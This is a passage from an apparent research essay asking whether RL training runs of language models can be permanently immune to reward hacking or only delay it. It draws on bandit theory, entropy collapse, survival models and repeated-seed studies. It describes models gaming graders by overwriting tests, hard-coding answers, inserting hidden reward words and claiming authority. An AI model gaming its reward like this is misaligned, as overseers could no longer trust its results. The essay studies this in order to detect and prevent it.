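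The difficulty of the visible task also changed how quickly the model learned the hack. With "silver" as the hidden word, the share of responses containing it reached 50% at step 38 when the model had to pass every check to earn any visible reward, which it almost never managed. When passing one easy check was enough, the visible reward was at its maximum from the start, and "silver" reached 50% at step 47. When passing any one of the checks was enough, it reached 50% at step 51. The hack was slower when the model could gradually improve its visible score, taking 58 steps when the score was an average over all the checks and 77 when it was an average over seven of them. Prime Intellect attributes this to the two rewards competing for influence over each update, so that the hidden reward has most influence when the visible one offers nothing more to learn. Banning the letter "v", which "silver"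 contains, encouraged the hack. The company thinks this is because the ban made a high visible score harder to reach.

Unlike most exploits, a hidden word earns extra reward even when the rest of the response is perfect, and the model can include it while following the instructions. In Deng and colleagues' programming environment, overwriting the tests adds nothing to the reward for a correct program. Making the visible task very easy sped up the hidden-word hack, but it should slow down or prevent hacking in an environment like theirs. So we can't conclude from the hidden-word results that an exploit will always take over when it has to compete with honest success.

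The company gives one time per condition and doesn't report repeated seeds. In its prompt experiments, an instruction not to write about metals brought the takeoff of "silver" forward from step 64 to step 41 in the one-billion-parameter model, and from step 66 to step 53 in a three-billion-parameter model. Permission to optimise for any scoring pattern brought it forward to step 51 in the smaller model, but the larger one did not hack within 100 steps. Repeated runs would help show whether that was an effect of the prompt, a run that would have hacked later, or one that would never have hacked.

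### The chance of discovery must not shrink too fast

The discovery arithmetic above holds p fixed until the exploit appears. In a real run, every update changes the model, including updates that have nothing to do with the exploit. Let p_t be the probability per rollout at step t in a run that has not yet sampled the exploit. The chance that it never does so is the product of (1 − p_t)^N over all steps, or approximately

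exp(−N Σ p_t)

when p_t is small. As with the total hazard, every run samples the exploit eventually if the sum is infinite, and some runs never do if it is finite. The argument that every run will hack therefore rests on the premise that the chance of discovery does not shrink so fast that its sum stays finite.

The sum is infinite if p_t never falls below some fixed positive value, however small, or if it falls in proportion to 1/t. But suppose p_t starts at 0.001% and halves every 100 steps, with 256 rollouts per step. The exploit would then appear an expected 0.37 times over an endless run, and about 69% of runs would never sample it. If p_t instead stayed at 0.001%, over 99% of runs would sample the exploit by step 2,000. If p_t started at 0.09% and halved every 100 steps, the exploit would still appear an expected 33 times, so nearly every run would sample it.

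Each appearance of the exploit must also reinforce it enough, even late in the run. If the learning rate falls over the run, as it does in Deng and colleagues' experiments, an exploit that first appears near the end gets little reinforcement. Even at a constant learning rate, p_t may fall as the model's answers become less varied, and the exploit may lose its advantage as honest solutions become more common.

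## How a run could lose the chance of finding the exploit

A run may never reward hack if the exploit becomes rarer or less rewarding fast enough. Some causes of this decline would last however long training continued, but others end as soon as the training problems or the learning rate change.

### Settling for a worse action

Theorists have studied early commitment in bandit problems, where an algorithm repeatedly picks one of a fixed set of actions and receives a reward for it. The algorithm keeps a number called a logit for each action and picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its logit (a softmax policy). It adjusts the logits after each pick. In the analogy to reward hacking, the exploit is the action with the higher average reward and honest work is the action with the lower one, so a run is immune to reward hacking if it settles on honest work forever.

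Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, measure how fast an algorithm commits by supposing that it happens to pick the same action a every time. Let π_t(a) be the probability of that action after t such picks. The committal rate of a is the least upper bound of the values of α for which

t^α · (1 − π_t(a))

stays bounded as t grows. If the probability of picking anything else falls as 1/t, the rate is 1. If it falls exponentially, the rate is infinite. Mei and colleagues prove that an algorithm can be certain of reaching the best action only if no worse action has a rate above 1. With a rate above 1, the probabilities of picking anything else have a finite sum, so, as with a finite total hazard, the algorithm has a positive chance of picking a for ever.

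Natural policy gradient, a method that speeds up learning, has an infinite committal rate. When it picks action a and receives reward r, it adds ηr/π(a) to that action's logit, where η is the learning rate. Suppose two actions start equally likely and ηr is 1 for the worse one. Picking the worse action once raises its probability from 50% to 88%, picking it twice raises it to 96%, and three times to 98.5%. The product of these probabilities over all steps is 0.41, so 41% of runs would never try the better action, however long they lasted.

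Plain softmax policy gradient multiplies the change by 1 − π(a), so the steps shrink as an action becomes more likely. In the same example, after t picks of the worse action, the chance of picking the better one is about 1/(2t), which is a committal rate of exactly 1. These chances add up without limit, so the share of runs that have never tried the better action falls to zero, roughly as 1/√t.

A rate of 1 does not by itself guarantee success. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) later proved that the plain method reaches the best action with probability one if the learning rate is constant and small enough. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the result to any constant learning rate.

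With two actions, a run keeps picking both forever. To see why, suppose it eventually picked only one. The other action's probabilities would then add up to a finite total over the whole run. The dominant action's logit rises in proportion to those same probabilities, so it could rise only a finite amount, and the other action's probability would stay above some positive value. The run would therefore pick that action again, which contradicts the assumption. On average, each step raises the better action's logit by ηπ(1 − π)Δ, where π is its probability and Δ is the gap in average reward. Because both actions recur, these gains add up without limit and outgrow the random fluctuations, so π tends to one.

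A run can take a very long time to settle on the best action. *Small steps no more* reports simulations with four actions, ten runs at each learning rate and a million steps per run. All the runs at rates of 1 and 10 converged quickly. After a million steps, one of the ten runs at a rate of 100 was still far from the best action, as were three of the ten at 1,000. The proof implies that these runs would eventually reach it, and one run at a rate of 100 did recover after a long stretch of almost no progress. The paper leaves open why high learning rates cause such long delays. The two-action example suggests one reason, because the share of runs that have never tried the better action eventually falls as t^(−1/(2ηr)). With ηr at 10, halving that share takes about a million times more training. A survival curve from such runs would look flat over any length of training a laboratory could practically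 run, even though every run would eventually try the better action.

### From bandits to language models

Mei and colleagues argued in 2021 that some seeds must fail with popular methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), because these methods derive from natural policy gradient. This argument may not show that some runs of GRPO, a variant of PPO, settle on honest work for good, because GRPO also subtracts the group's mean reward. According to the 2023 paper, subtracting the policy's expected reward restores the guarantee for natural policy gradient. If every rollout in a group does the same thing for the same reward, GRPO makes no update, so repetition alone cannot make a run settle on that behaviour.

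The convergence theorems don't apply to language models either. They assume a fixed list of actions, each with its own logit, and no two with the same average reward. They also assume a constant learning rate and no clipping or KL penalty. The assumption of separate logits matters most. In a bandit, once an action is rare, its logit hardly changes when the algorithm picks something else, which keeps its probability from falling too fast. A language model uses the same parameters for everything it writes, so thousands of updates on honest solutions can lower the probability of an exploit that no rollout contained, and no theorem guarantees that this effect weakens as the exploit gets rarer. A language model could therefore commit permanently to honest solutions, but the bandit results don't show that this happens.

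### Rare answers and entropy collapse

There is direct evidence that this kind of training squeezes out rare ways of earning the reward. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive an equation for two outcomes i and j with probabilities p and advantages a (here the reward minus the average reward). Under idealised, noise-free learning,

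d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

If two outcomes earn the same above-average reward, the more likely one gains probability relative to the other. A rare outcome can become relatively rarer even if it earns a higher reward. Suppose honest solutions make up 50% of attempts and have an advantage of 0.1, while the exploit makes up 0.1% and has an advantage of 1. Multiplying each share by its advantage gives 0.05 for honest solutions and 0.001 for the exploit, so the exploit becomes rarer relative to honest solutions.

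Sampling adds to the problem. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group of N rollouts changes the model without containing a given rare way of succeeding. If all successful attempts together have probability μ and the rare kind has probability τ, the chance is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

The first term is the chance that the rare kind is absent, and the other two subtract the cases where every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, since those produce no update. With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.001, the chance that a group produces an update but contains no rare solution is 50% for groups of two, 98% for groups of eight and 97% for groups of 32. It falls much lower only for very large groups, reaching 37% at a thousand rollouts. Most updates in ordinary training therefore come from groups with no rare solution, so they can reinforce only the common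 ones.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, observed the result in problems with several correct answers. Before training, a three-billion-parameter model solved 73 of 128 test problems in Python in more than one way. After training with a variant of GRPO, it did so for as few as 22. They also checked whether more training would bring the lost answers back. In runs across five kinds of problem, the chance that two correct answers to the same problem differed was 0.4% after eight passes through the training problems. After twelve passes it was 1.3%. Increasing the group size from 16 to 24 instead brought it to 0.8%. An extension of one half is far too short to show that the loss is permanent, but it gives no sign of a quick recovery.

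Their mathematical model helps to judge how permanent the loss is. As an answer's probability approaches zero, so do its chance of appearing in a group and its expected share of the update. In the limit, the most likely correct answer has all the probability. But whether a run becomes immune to the exploit depends on how fast the other answers decline. I solved the model's equations for a case with one honest answer, one wrong answer and one rare exploit that earns the same reward as the honest answer. Once the honest answer dominates, the exploit's probability falls as 1/√t. These probabilities sum to infinity, so every run would still sample the exploit eventually. Adding more kinds of wrong answer brings the decline closer to 1/t, but never faster than that, so in this model losing variety delays discovery without preventing it. However, the model gives every answer its own logit, so it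 leaves out the shared parameters that could make the decline faster in practice.

Researchers often track the loss of variety through entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) reports that entropy often falls steadily during GRPO training. *STARE* (2026) reports that the resulting entropy collapse makes the rollouts in a group nearly identical and limits how many training steps are useful, and that a higher sampling temperature only delays the collapse. Yet collapse can also preserve the exploit's remaining probability. Once the rollouts in every group earn the same reward, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, and the model stops changing unless something else updates its parameters. If the exploit's probability is then one in a billion per rollout, it stays there, and with 256 rollouts per step the median wait for its first appearance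 is about 2.7 million steps. The run is immune in practice, but it is strictly immune only if the laboratory samples from just the most likely tokens and the collapsed model has left out one that the exploit needs, because nothing will then bring that token back.

Many recipes include measures against collapse. *MCPO* (2026) describes several, including a looser clipping limit on increases in probability, which leaves more room for unlikely outputs to grow. A KL penalty works against collapse more directly. If β is the weight of the penalty, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty gives each output a probability proportional to

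(its starting probability) × exp(reward/β).

An exploit that earns the maximum reward is at least as likely under this policy as it was at the start. Training may stop well short of that policy, but the penalty pulls towards it, so permanent immunity is less plausible in recipes that weight the penalty heavily. D'Aliberti and colleagues propose replay as a remedy, which stores one example of each successful answer and keeps training on it. This would also preserve an exploit that the run had discovered, but it has no effect on one that the run has never sampled.

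### A dangerous period that closes

Collapse can be a way of cheating. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) studies training without reference answers, in which the model earns reward for agreeing with its own most frequent answer. It can earn full reward by giving the same answer to every problem. In Ding's mathematical model, each problem has two possible answers, and a bias shared across problems can push the model towards the same answer on all of them. The bias grows while the model is undecided, which in the simplest case means giving each answer between 21% and 79% of the time. The bias starts to shrink as the model becomes surer of different answers to different problems.

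Whether a model learns to cheat depends on whether the bias can overturn enough answers before the model becomes sure of them. With more training problems, the model becomes sure of each answer more slowly, so the bias has more time to act. The initial bias comes from random sampling, so two runs of the same recipe could end differently if the number of problems is near the critical number. In Ding's simulations, models that started out confident never collapsed, even with much longer training.

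In the mathematical model, this immunity lasts for any length of training. Ding warns that it may not last in a neural network, where training changes how strongly one problem affects another. In experiments with a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, predictions based on its initial state underestimated how often collapse occurred. So a run that has safely left one dangerous period may enter another as its internal features change.

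### When honest work pays as much

Where an exploit earns no more than a correct solution, as in Deng and colleagues' programming task, training doesn't reinforce it on problems that the model solves in every attempt. Training reinforces the exploit most on problems that the model cannot solve. In groups of eight attempts, an accepted exploit's advantage is about 2.5 when every honest attempt fails, but it averages about 0.22 when honest attempts succeed 90% of the time and about 0.02 when they succeed 99% of the time. On problems the model usually solves, honest successes receive the same advantage as an exploit in the same group, so the update doesn't favour cheating over a correct solution.

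A run that learns to solve its training problems before it finds the exploit may remove most of the incentive to hack. Runs of the same recipe could differ in which comes first. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulates 6,000 problems whose starting difficulty matches that of a real mathematics dataset. During training, the share of groups with identical rewards rises towards one, mostly because every attempt in a group succeeds. Some recipes, such as DAPO, keep replacing these groups with new samples until they get mixed rewards. This speeds up honest learning but concentrates training on problems where some attempts still fail, and an exploit has an advantage on those problems.

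Immunity of this kind lasts only while honest work stays as reliable as the exploit. If honest attempts succeed 99% of the time and the grader always accepts the exploit, cheating still earns slightly more reward on average. If the model can never solve a few of the problems, perhaps because their tests are wrong, it would have a much stronger incentive to cheat on them throughout the run. Training can also create such problems. According to *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), training on problems that the model already often solves can make correct solutions to harder ones less likely. The same interference might also make the exploit less likely on those harder problems, so its overall effect on the hazard is uncertain. If a laboratory later adds harder problems, a model that previously had no reason to cheat may then have one.

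### Learning rates that fall to zero

Once the learning rate reaches zero, a run can no longer learn to reward hack. The model may still sample the exploit, but no update makes it more common, so an exploit that was rare when learning stopped stays rare.

Under a cosine schedule that falls to zero, most of the learning happens well before the last step. Only about 2.5% of the summed learning rate remains after three quarters of the run, and about 0.16% remains for the final tenth. An exploit that first appears at step 150 of a 200-step run therefore has very little chance of becoming dominant. The survival curve will tend to flatten towards the end even if every run would have hacked at a constant learning rate, so the plateau is weak evidence about whether the remaining runs have lost the ability to learn the exploit.

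Learning can continue even as the learning rate falls. In an endless run, rates that fall as 1/t add up to an infinite total, and Mei and colleagues list earlier proofs of convergence in bandits that use rates falling as 1/t or 1/√t. If the rate falls as 1/t², the total is finite, and the parameters can move only a finite distance as long as the size of each update is limited. Some runs may then never reach the exploit.

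A learning rate of zero prevents a model from learning the exploit only while the rate stays at zero. If the laboratory starts another stage of training with the same flawed grader, the model begins with the probability of exploiting the grader that it had at the end of the first stage.

### Exploits beyond the model's ability

A run may also show no reward hacking because the model cannot yet carry out the exploit. Suppose an exploit requires three operations, such as finding the grader's file, understanding its format and changing the recorded result, and the model has a 1% chance of completing each. If the operations are independent, the model completes the exploit in one in a million rollouts on average, and with 256 rollouts per step the median wait for the first exploit is about 2,700 steps. If training raises each probability to 10%, the rate rises to one in a thousand and the median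 wait falls to three steps.

Here, a run that hasn't hacked yet becomes more likely to start as training continues, so a long period without hacking is no evidence that it never will. All runs of the recipe would also start without the skill the exploit requires, and they might begin to hack at similar times once they acquired it. This is consistent with EleutherAI's model, which did not use four types of exploit until much later in its training, though supervised examples of cheating drove that change.

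Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can make a model able to find such an exploit. Plyusov and colleagues cite several studies in which it mainly makes a model better at selecting solutions it could already produce. If that is generally true, a run may never find an exploit far beyond the starting model's ability. They also cite researchers who argue that long or carefully scaled training can extend what a model can do.

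Whether a run starts to reward hack may depend on which skills the honest task rewards. Training on programming problems gives a model practice in reading files and writing functions, and it could use both skills to exploit a grader. An exploit that requires a skill the task never rewards could stay improbable for much longer. But the practice that makes an exploit possible also helps the model solve more of the training problems, so it gains less by cheating on them. A run could therefore start hacking if the model learned to manipulate the grader while it still failed many of the hard problems, but stay free of hacking if the model learned to solve them first.

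## What repeated training runs have shown

A recipe would be most informative if some of its runs hacked early and others went a very long time without hacking, but few published recipes show this split. In studies that report outcomes for each run, runs of the same recipe have mostly ended the same way. Either all of them hacked, at different times, or none had hacked by the end of training. Mixed outcomes have appeared mainly in training that included some measure against hacking.

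### Overwriting the tests

Much of the evidence comes from programming exercises with the run_tests() loophole described earlier. Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda built such an environment and first reported on it in December 2025. They trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, for 200 steps without countermeasures, using three seeds. All three runs hacked, typically after 80 to 100 steps. On test problems, the trained models hacked in about 79% of attempts on average. In another 14%, they solved the problem but also overwrote the tests.

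Because only three runs were done, up to 63% of runs could still be immune at the 95% confidence level, even though all three learned to hack. The researchers also chose problems hard enough to bring on hacking within a reasonable number of steps, so the result is weak evidence about environments not tuned this way. They tried four variants of the prompt and the loophole, with one run each, and the model learned to hack in all four within 200 steps. In one variant, however, the hacking rate reached only about 21%, which would not count as onset if the threshold were 50%.

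Other people have since run the published code. One user who trained without countermeasures reported almost no hacking. Another reproduced the hacking, but sped up the experiment by mixing in answers from a checkpoint that already hacked. The first user's model could be one that would never hack much, or one that would start with longer training, or the user could have set up the run wrongly. Nobody has published a continuation of that run.

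The December experiments also tested countermeasures. In most of them, a monitor flagged suspected hacks, and training either penalised or excluded the flagged rollouts. Most of these runs ended either with almost no hacking or with a breakout of hacking in 40% to 60% of rollouts.

Outcomes would fall into two clusters even if every run eventually hacked and some only started later, because hacking rises so steeply that a run spends little time at intermediate rates. If every run had a constant hazard of 0.006 per step of starting to rise, and the rise took 20 steps, then at step 200 about 30% of runs would not have started, about 66% would have finished, and only about 4% would be partway up.

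Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, repeated each experiment with ten seeds and doubled the horizon for the programming task to 400 steps. Most runs still hacked under penalties from the simpler monitors. They then trained a more specific monitor on outputs from the first three runs without countermeasures. When they trained again with the same three seeds, none of the new runs hacked. The same seed can therefore lead to hacking under one set of incentives and not under another.

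Wong and colleagues count a run as hacking when exploiting responses outnumber correct ones, or when correctness drops below half the starting model's rate. The model solved about 35% of problems when hacking broke out, so a run could meet this definition well before half of its rollouts hacked. They say they train long enough for hacking to become fully established if it occurs at all. That is a sensible rule for comparing countermeasures, but under it, a run that is clean at step 400 counts as one that doesn't hack.

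Each of their seeds also reshuffles the training problems. Since a recipe here includes the order of the problems, their ten runs strictly speaking follow ten different recipes. That may matter, because Deng and colleagues found that four orderings of the same problems chosen to delay hacking had median onsets 97% later, on average, than four ordinary orderings.

Wong and colleagues added two environments where hacking is less clear-cut. In one, a model answers medical questions and earns partial reward for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. In the other, it writes biographies and can gain reward by adding claims at the expense of accuracy. Hacking in these environments increases gradually rather than suddenly, so the recorded onset time depends more on the threshold. An earlier workshop paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), used the programming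 and medical environments and listed variability between training runs as one difficulty in testing countermeasures.

### How much onset varies between seeds

Deng and colleagues collected the largest set of repeated runs to develop their forecasts of onset. It contains 325 runs of 33 recipes, with 75,399 training steps in total. Most of the runs use the test-overwriting loophole, with Qwen3 models of 0.6 or 4 billion parameters. Another 20 use a different loophole, in which the model sees a few example tests and can hard-code their answers.

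Unlike Wong and colleagues, they fixed the order of the problems within a recipe. They trained the larger model ten times on each of eight recipes, then repeatedly split each set of ten runs at random into two groups of five. The two groups' median onsets differed by 24% on average. The gap was 9% when the easiest problems came first and 45% when the problems most prone to hacking came last. If onset times follow a bell curve, the 9% and 45% gaps correspond to standard deviations of roughly 15% and 70% of the typical onset.

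Both figures are well above the 6% expected if onset required 300 exploits arriving at a steady rate. Runs of the same recipe therefore differ by more than random variation in when exploits arrive would explain. One likely reason is that each rewarded exploit makes the next one more likely, so small early differences grow. Under some of these recipes, it isn't unusual for a run to take twice as long as the others, and a laboratory that stopped such a run early would have no reason to think it would never reward hack.

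The rate of hacking before training did not determine the timing of onset either. At first, the most common way to pass only the example tests in the hard-coding environment was to write an ordinary wrong program. Hard-coding the answers was much rarer, yet it came to dominate. This seems to conflict with Lyu and colleagues' finding that onset comes sooner for exploits that initially earn more rewards, but they compared cheating phrases with acceptance rates measured beforehand, in one small model under nearly fixed training settings. Deng and colleagues changed the starting model, the order of problems and the learning rate, all of which can affect how quickly a rewarded exploit spreads.

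The data set probably contains a recipe under which no run hacked. Its learning rate was 0.00003, compared with 0.00007 for the other seven recipes in the main test. It is the only recipe for which every reported error is zero. Across 100 random splits of its ten runs into two groups of five, both groups always had the same median and the same 20th percentile. Ten runs are unlikely to reach onset at exactly the same step by chance. Deng and colleagues assign a run without onset its last step, so ten such runs of equal length would all have the same value. A single early onset would normally have shifted the 20th percentile of its group, which suggests that all ten runs ended without onset. This is an inference from the errors, because the paper does not list the runs without onset.

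Hacking may have developed too slowly to appear in the ten runs. If the effect of each update is proportional to the learning rate, hacking that starts at step 90 under the usual rate would start at step 210 under the lower one. The learning rate also falls during each run, which would delay hacking further. The test-overwriting runs with the four-billion-parameter model averaged 193 steps. A late start could therefore explain the lack of hacking in all ten runs, but it is also possible that they would never have hacked.

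The convention for censored runs also affects the summary figures. On this recipe, the forecasting method and the five real runs all give the final step, so the forecast error and the gap between groups of real runs are both zero. Excluding the recipe raises the average forecast error from 11.3% to 12.9% and the average gap between groups of real runs from 24% to 27%.

### Clean runs tend to share a recipe

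Lyu and colleagues planted cheating patterns in the starting models, then trained three runs on hard problems against each of their four main judges. Two judges were exploited in all three runs, one in none, and the fourth, a small reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, in one. The fourth judge's result looks like the kind of split we would see if some fraction of runs were immune to reward hacking.

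But the three runs had different planting rates, and only the run that hacked had an exploit that started above 1.92 expected rewards per step, the lowest starting rate from which any exploit took hold in the main runs. The different recipes can therefore explain why only one run hacked, without appealing to luck. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, chosen to occur and be accepted often enough to spread, and all six runs hacked.

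In a study from the UK AI Security Institute, repeated runs of the same model also had the same outcome. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained two sizes each of two openly available model families, Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, on programming problems with three known exploits. They first fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the exploits, then ran reinforcement learning with two seeds per model and no mention of the exploits in the prompt. All four Olmo runs learned to hack, and none of the four GPT-OSS runs did.

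Two seeds per model are too few to rule out that the same recipe produces hacking in some runs and not in others. If every run had an independent 30% chance of staying clean, both seeds would agree for all four models about 11% of the time. Still, a difference between model families is a more natural explanation than chance.

The GPT-OSS models stayed clean even though they were able to learn to hack. When the researchers combined the documents with a prompt that described the exploits, all four models learned to hack. In a more varied set of programming environments, GPT-OSS 120b has also learned to hack through reinforcement learning without such documents or hints. Its clean runs in this experiment are therefore only weak evidence about how it would behave with a different training setup or longer training.

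Golechha and colleagues were reproducing an Anthropic experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who point to a similar case in commercial training. Some exploits were known to be available during the training of Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier Anthropic model, but the model did not use them. Without repeated runs, we can't tell whether it would have used them with a different seed or with longer training.

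EleutherAI had trouble getting models to reward hack. Its environment contains about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit, some as simple as inserting a particular comment. The group mainly trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It varied the training settings and the mix of exploits, and in some versions let the model try again after feedback. No run within the group's budget reached a high rate of hacking unless the prompt asked the model to look for exploits.

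In the one training curve that EleutherAI shows, a measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward. This rise may have had little to do with learning an exploit, because the measure counted every program that passed the flawed grader and failed the secure one, and many of those were honest programs with bugs. A slow rise in actual exploits would be expected from a run that starts hacking late, but not from one that never hacks.

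Comparing these studies also weakens the idea that some models generally resist reward hacking. A Qwen 3 model hacked within about 100 steps in the test-overwriting environment, while larger Qwen 3 models rarely hacked in EleutherAI's environment. EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of some exploits and tested them on others without asking them to cheat. GPT-OSS 20B used the new exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in under 5%. Yet GPT-OSS did not hack in Golechha and colleagues' experiments.

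A small change in training can also cause reward hacking in a run that would otherwise have almost none. Khalifa and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned their resistant models on data with 1.2% cheating solutions before reinforcement learning. Hacking rates in the two most affected models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, peaked between 80% and 90% during training. When the researchers removed the cheating examples from the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B and repeated the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero throughout.

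Llama 3.2 3B looked fairly resistant in the main experiment, where it hacked less than 20% of the time after training on data with about 190 cheating solutions among 15,600. But it reached about 80% in the test with 2,000 solutions, even when only 100 of them were cheats, which was a smaller number but a larger share of the data. Its low rate in the main experiment therefore doesn't show that it is generally immune. These comparisons use one training curve per condition, so they can't show how often a second seed would have ended differently.

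### What happened in longer runs

The table lists the main results. A dash means there is no single figure. Unless otherwise noted in the table, a run counts as having hacked if it met its own study's definition.

| Model and training | Source | Runs | Horizon in steps | Runs that hacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, test overwriting, no countermeasures | December 2025 runs | 3 | 200 | 3 |
| Qwen3-4B, test overwriting, simpler monitors | Wong and colleagues | 10 per monitor | 400 | most |
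| Qwen3-4B, test overwriting, seven recipes | Deng and colleagues | 70 | about 190 on average | some in every recipe (inferred) |
| Qwen3-4B, test overwriting, lower learning rate | Deng and colleagues | 10 | about 190 on average | probably 0 (inferred) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 14 planted patterns, hard problems | Lyu and colleagues | 21 | 300 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 14 planted patterns, easy problems | Lyu and colleagues | 12 | 300 | 0 |
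| Qwen2.5-1.5B, two planted patterns, hard problems | Lyu and colleagues | 6 | 300 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nothing planted, hard problems | Lyu and colleagues | 3 | 300 | 0 |
| Olmo 3, two sizes, synthetic documents | Golechha and colleagues | 4 | – | 4 |
| GPT-OSS, two sizes, synthetic documents | Golechha and colleagues | 4 | – | 0 |
| Eight models, reinforcement learning alone | Khalifa and colleagues | 8 | about 470 to 625 | 2 |
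| Six of those models, after fine-tuning with 1.2% cheating | Khalifa and colleagues | 6 | about 470 to 625 | 2 above 80% |
| Qwen 3, mainly 8B and 14B, no request to hack | EleutherAI | – | – | none at a high rate |

The horizons for Khalifa and colleagues are calculated from five passes through 3,000 or 4,000 problems in batches of 32, depending on whether the 1,000 validation problems count towards the total. All numerical horizons in the table are below 1,000 steps.

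Some runs switched to a different exploit after the first had taken hold. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the second exploit passed the threshold 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. These second exploits had started at between 0.89 and 1.46 expected rewards per step, lower than the starting level of any exploit that took hold in the main runs. If those runs had stopped when the first exploit appeared, the second would have been censored, even though it was about to spread. Lyu and colleagues attribute the switch to the rising standard within each group. Once most rollouts used the first exploit, another exploit could gain an advantage only if the judge accepted it more often.

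One pair of these runs provides contrary evidence. The two runs had the same judge and planting rates, but each started from a separately fine-tuned copy of the model. Both first learned to claim authority for an answer instead of working it out. In one run, simply asserting that the answer was correct then became the dominant exploit. In the other, that exploit would also have earned more reward, but it had disappeared from the model's outputs, and claiming authority stayed dominant to the end. This is the clearest recorded case of near-identical runs diverging because one had lost an exploit. It doesn't show that the loss was permanent, because the run ended at step 300 and an exploit absent from a sample of outputs may still have a small nonzero probability.

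In several long training runs, Golechha and colleagues saw a model learn to hack, drop to near-zero reward, and then learn to hack again more reliably. They have no explanation and suspect that it could be a quirk of the training. Under the definition of onset used here, such a run counts as hacking from the first rise. These runs suggest that a model whose hacking has fallen to zero may start hacking again.

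Researchers have trained beyond the usual length in a few cases. Wong and colleagues extended runs on easier problems from 400 to 800 steps, and the amount of hacking hardly changed. That fits the argument that a model has less to gain from cheating when it can solve its problems honestly. It also fits the possibility that every run hacks eventually but some start late. Under the gamma mixture with a = 0.5 and b = 20, which assumes this, 72% of the runs that were clean at step 400 would still be clean at step 800.

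*ViCo* (2026), a study of models that write code to reproduce charts, doubled the usual training length to 2,000 steps. The automatic reward and separate scores from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved together, and the researchers found no reward hacking. Chart quality fell slightly after step 1,500, from a score of 3.6 to 3.5. The researchers looked for a gap between the two scores and did not plant a known exploit, so the reward may have had no flaw that the model could exploit. The study therefore can't show that a model would go 2,000 steps without using an available exploit.

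No published experiment appears to have taken runs that ended clean despite a known exploit and continued them to ten or a hundred times their original length. The three clean runs in the laboratory example would have to continue to step 2,000 or 20,000. The longest extensions found were twofold, and neither study reports how many individual clean runs began to hack in the added steps.

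## Why short runs cannot separate immune runs from late ones

Without longer runs, a laboratory can judge only from how many runs hack before training stops, and when they start. Onsets may be frequent at first and then rare either because most of the susceptible runs have already hacked and the rest are immune, or because every run would hack eventually and the quickest have already done so. Over a few hundred steps, the survival curves, which show the fraction of runs that have not yet hacked, can be almost the same in both cases.

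### Three models of the same 20 runs

Suppose a laboratory runs one recipe 20 times for 200 steps each. Eight runs reach onset, at steps 4, 12, 22, 35, 50, 70, 100 and 166. The other 12 are censored at step 200.

Three of the survival models described earlier fit these runs. The first is a mixture cure model in which 60% of runs are immune and the rest have a constant hazard and a mean onset of 60 steps. The second is the heavy-tailed gamma mixture with a = 0.1875 and b = 16, in which no run is immune. The third gives every run the same constant hazard of 0.0028 per step (eight onsets divided by 2,859 observed steps).

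The log-likelihood measures how well each model fits, with higher values being better. It adds up ln(h(t)S(t)) over the onsets and ln(S(200)) over the censored runs. For the cure model, the eight onsets add up to 459 steps, so they contribute

8 ln(0.4/60) − 459/60 = −47.74.

S(200) is 0.6 + 0.4 exp(−200/60) = 0.614, so the 12 censored runs contribute 12 ln(0.614) = −5.85. The total is about −53.6. The same calculation for the other models gives the table below.

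| | Immune fraction | Clean at step 50 | At step 100 | At step 200 | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 runs | unknown | 75% | 65% | 60% | – |
| Cure model | 60% | 77% | 68% | 61% | −53.6 |
| Heavy-tailed model | 0 | 77% | 69% | 61% | −53.7 |
| Constant hazard | 0 | 87% | 76% | 57% | −55.0 |

The runs are only 1.1 times as probable under the cure model as under the heavy-tailed model. Up to step 200, the two models' curves differ by at most three percentage points, which is less than the five points that a single run out of 20 represents.

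The constant-hazard model fits worst, but it has only one adjustable parameter, while the other two models have two each. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) accounts for this by adding two points per parameter to minus twice the log-likelihood, and lower scores are better. The three scores are 111.2, 111.4 and 112.1, which are too close to favour any of the models. Even overwhelming evidence against a constant hazard would not favour immunity, because the hazard among clean runs falls over time in both of the other models.

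### Two kinds of identifiability

A parameter is identifiable if different values would lead to different observations. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues explain that a cure model must meet this requirement in two separate ways.

One concerns the formula. Suppose two versions of a mixture cure model, with immune fractions c₁ and c₂, give the same survival curve:

c₁ + (1 − c₁)S₁(t) = c₂ + (1 − c₂)S₂(t) for every t ≥ 0,

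where S₁ and S₂ are the curves for the susceptible runs. The model is identifiable if this can happen only when c₁ = c₂ and S₁ = S₂. Hanin and Huang (2014), in *Identifiability of cure models revisited*, worked out when this holds for mixture models and for models with a bounded cumulative hazard. Mixtures with a Weibull, gamma or lognormal curve for the susceptible group meet the condition. But it compares the curves at every t, including all the steps after the laboratory stops.

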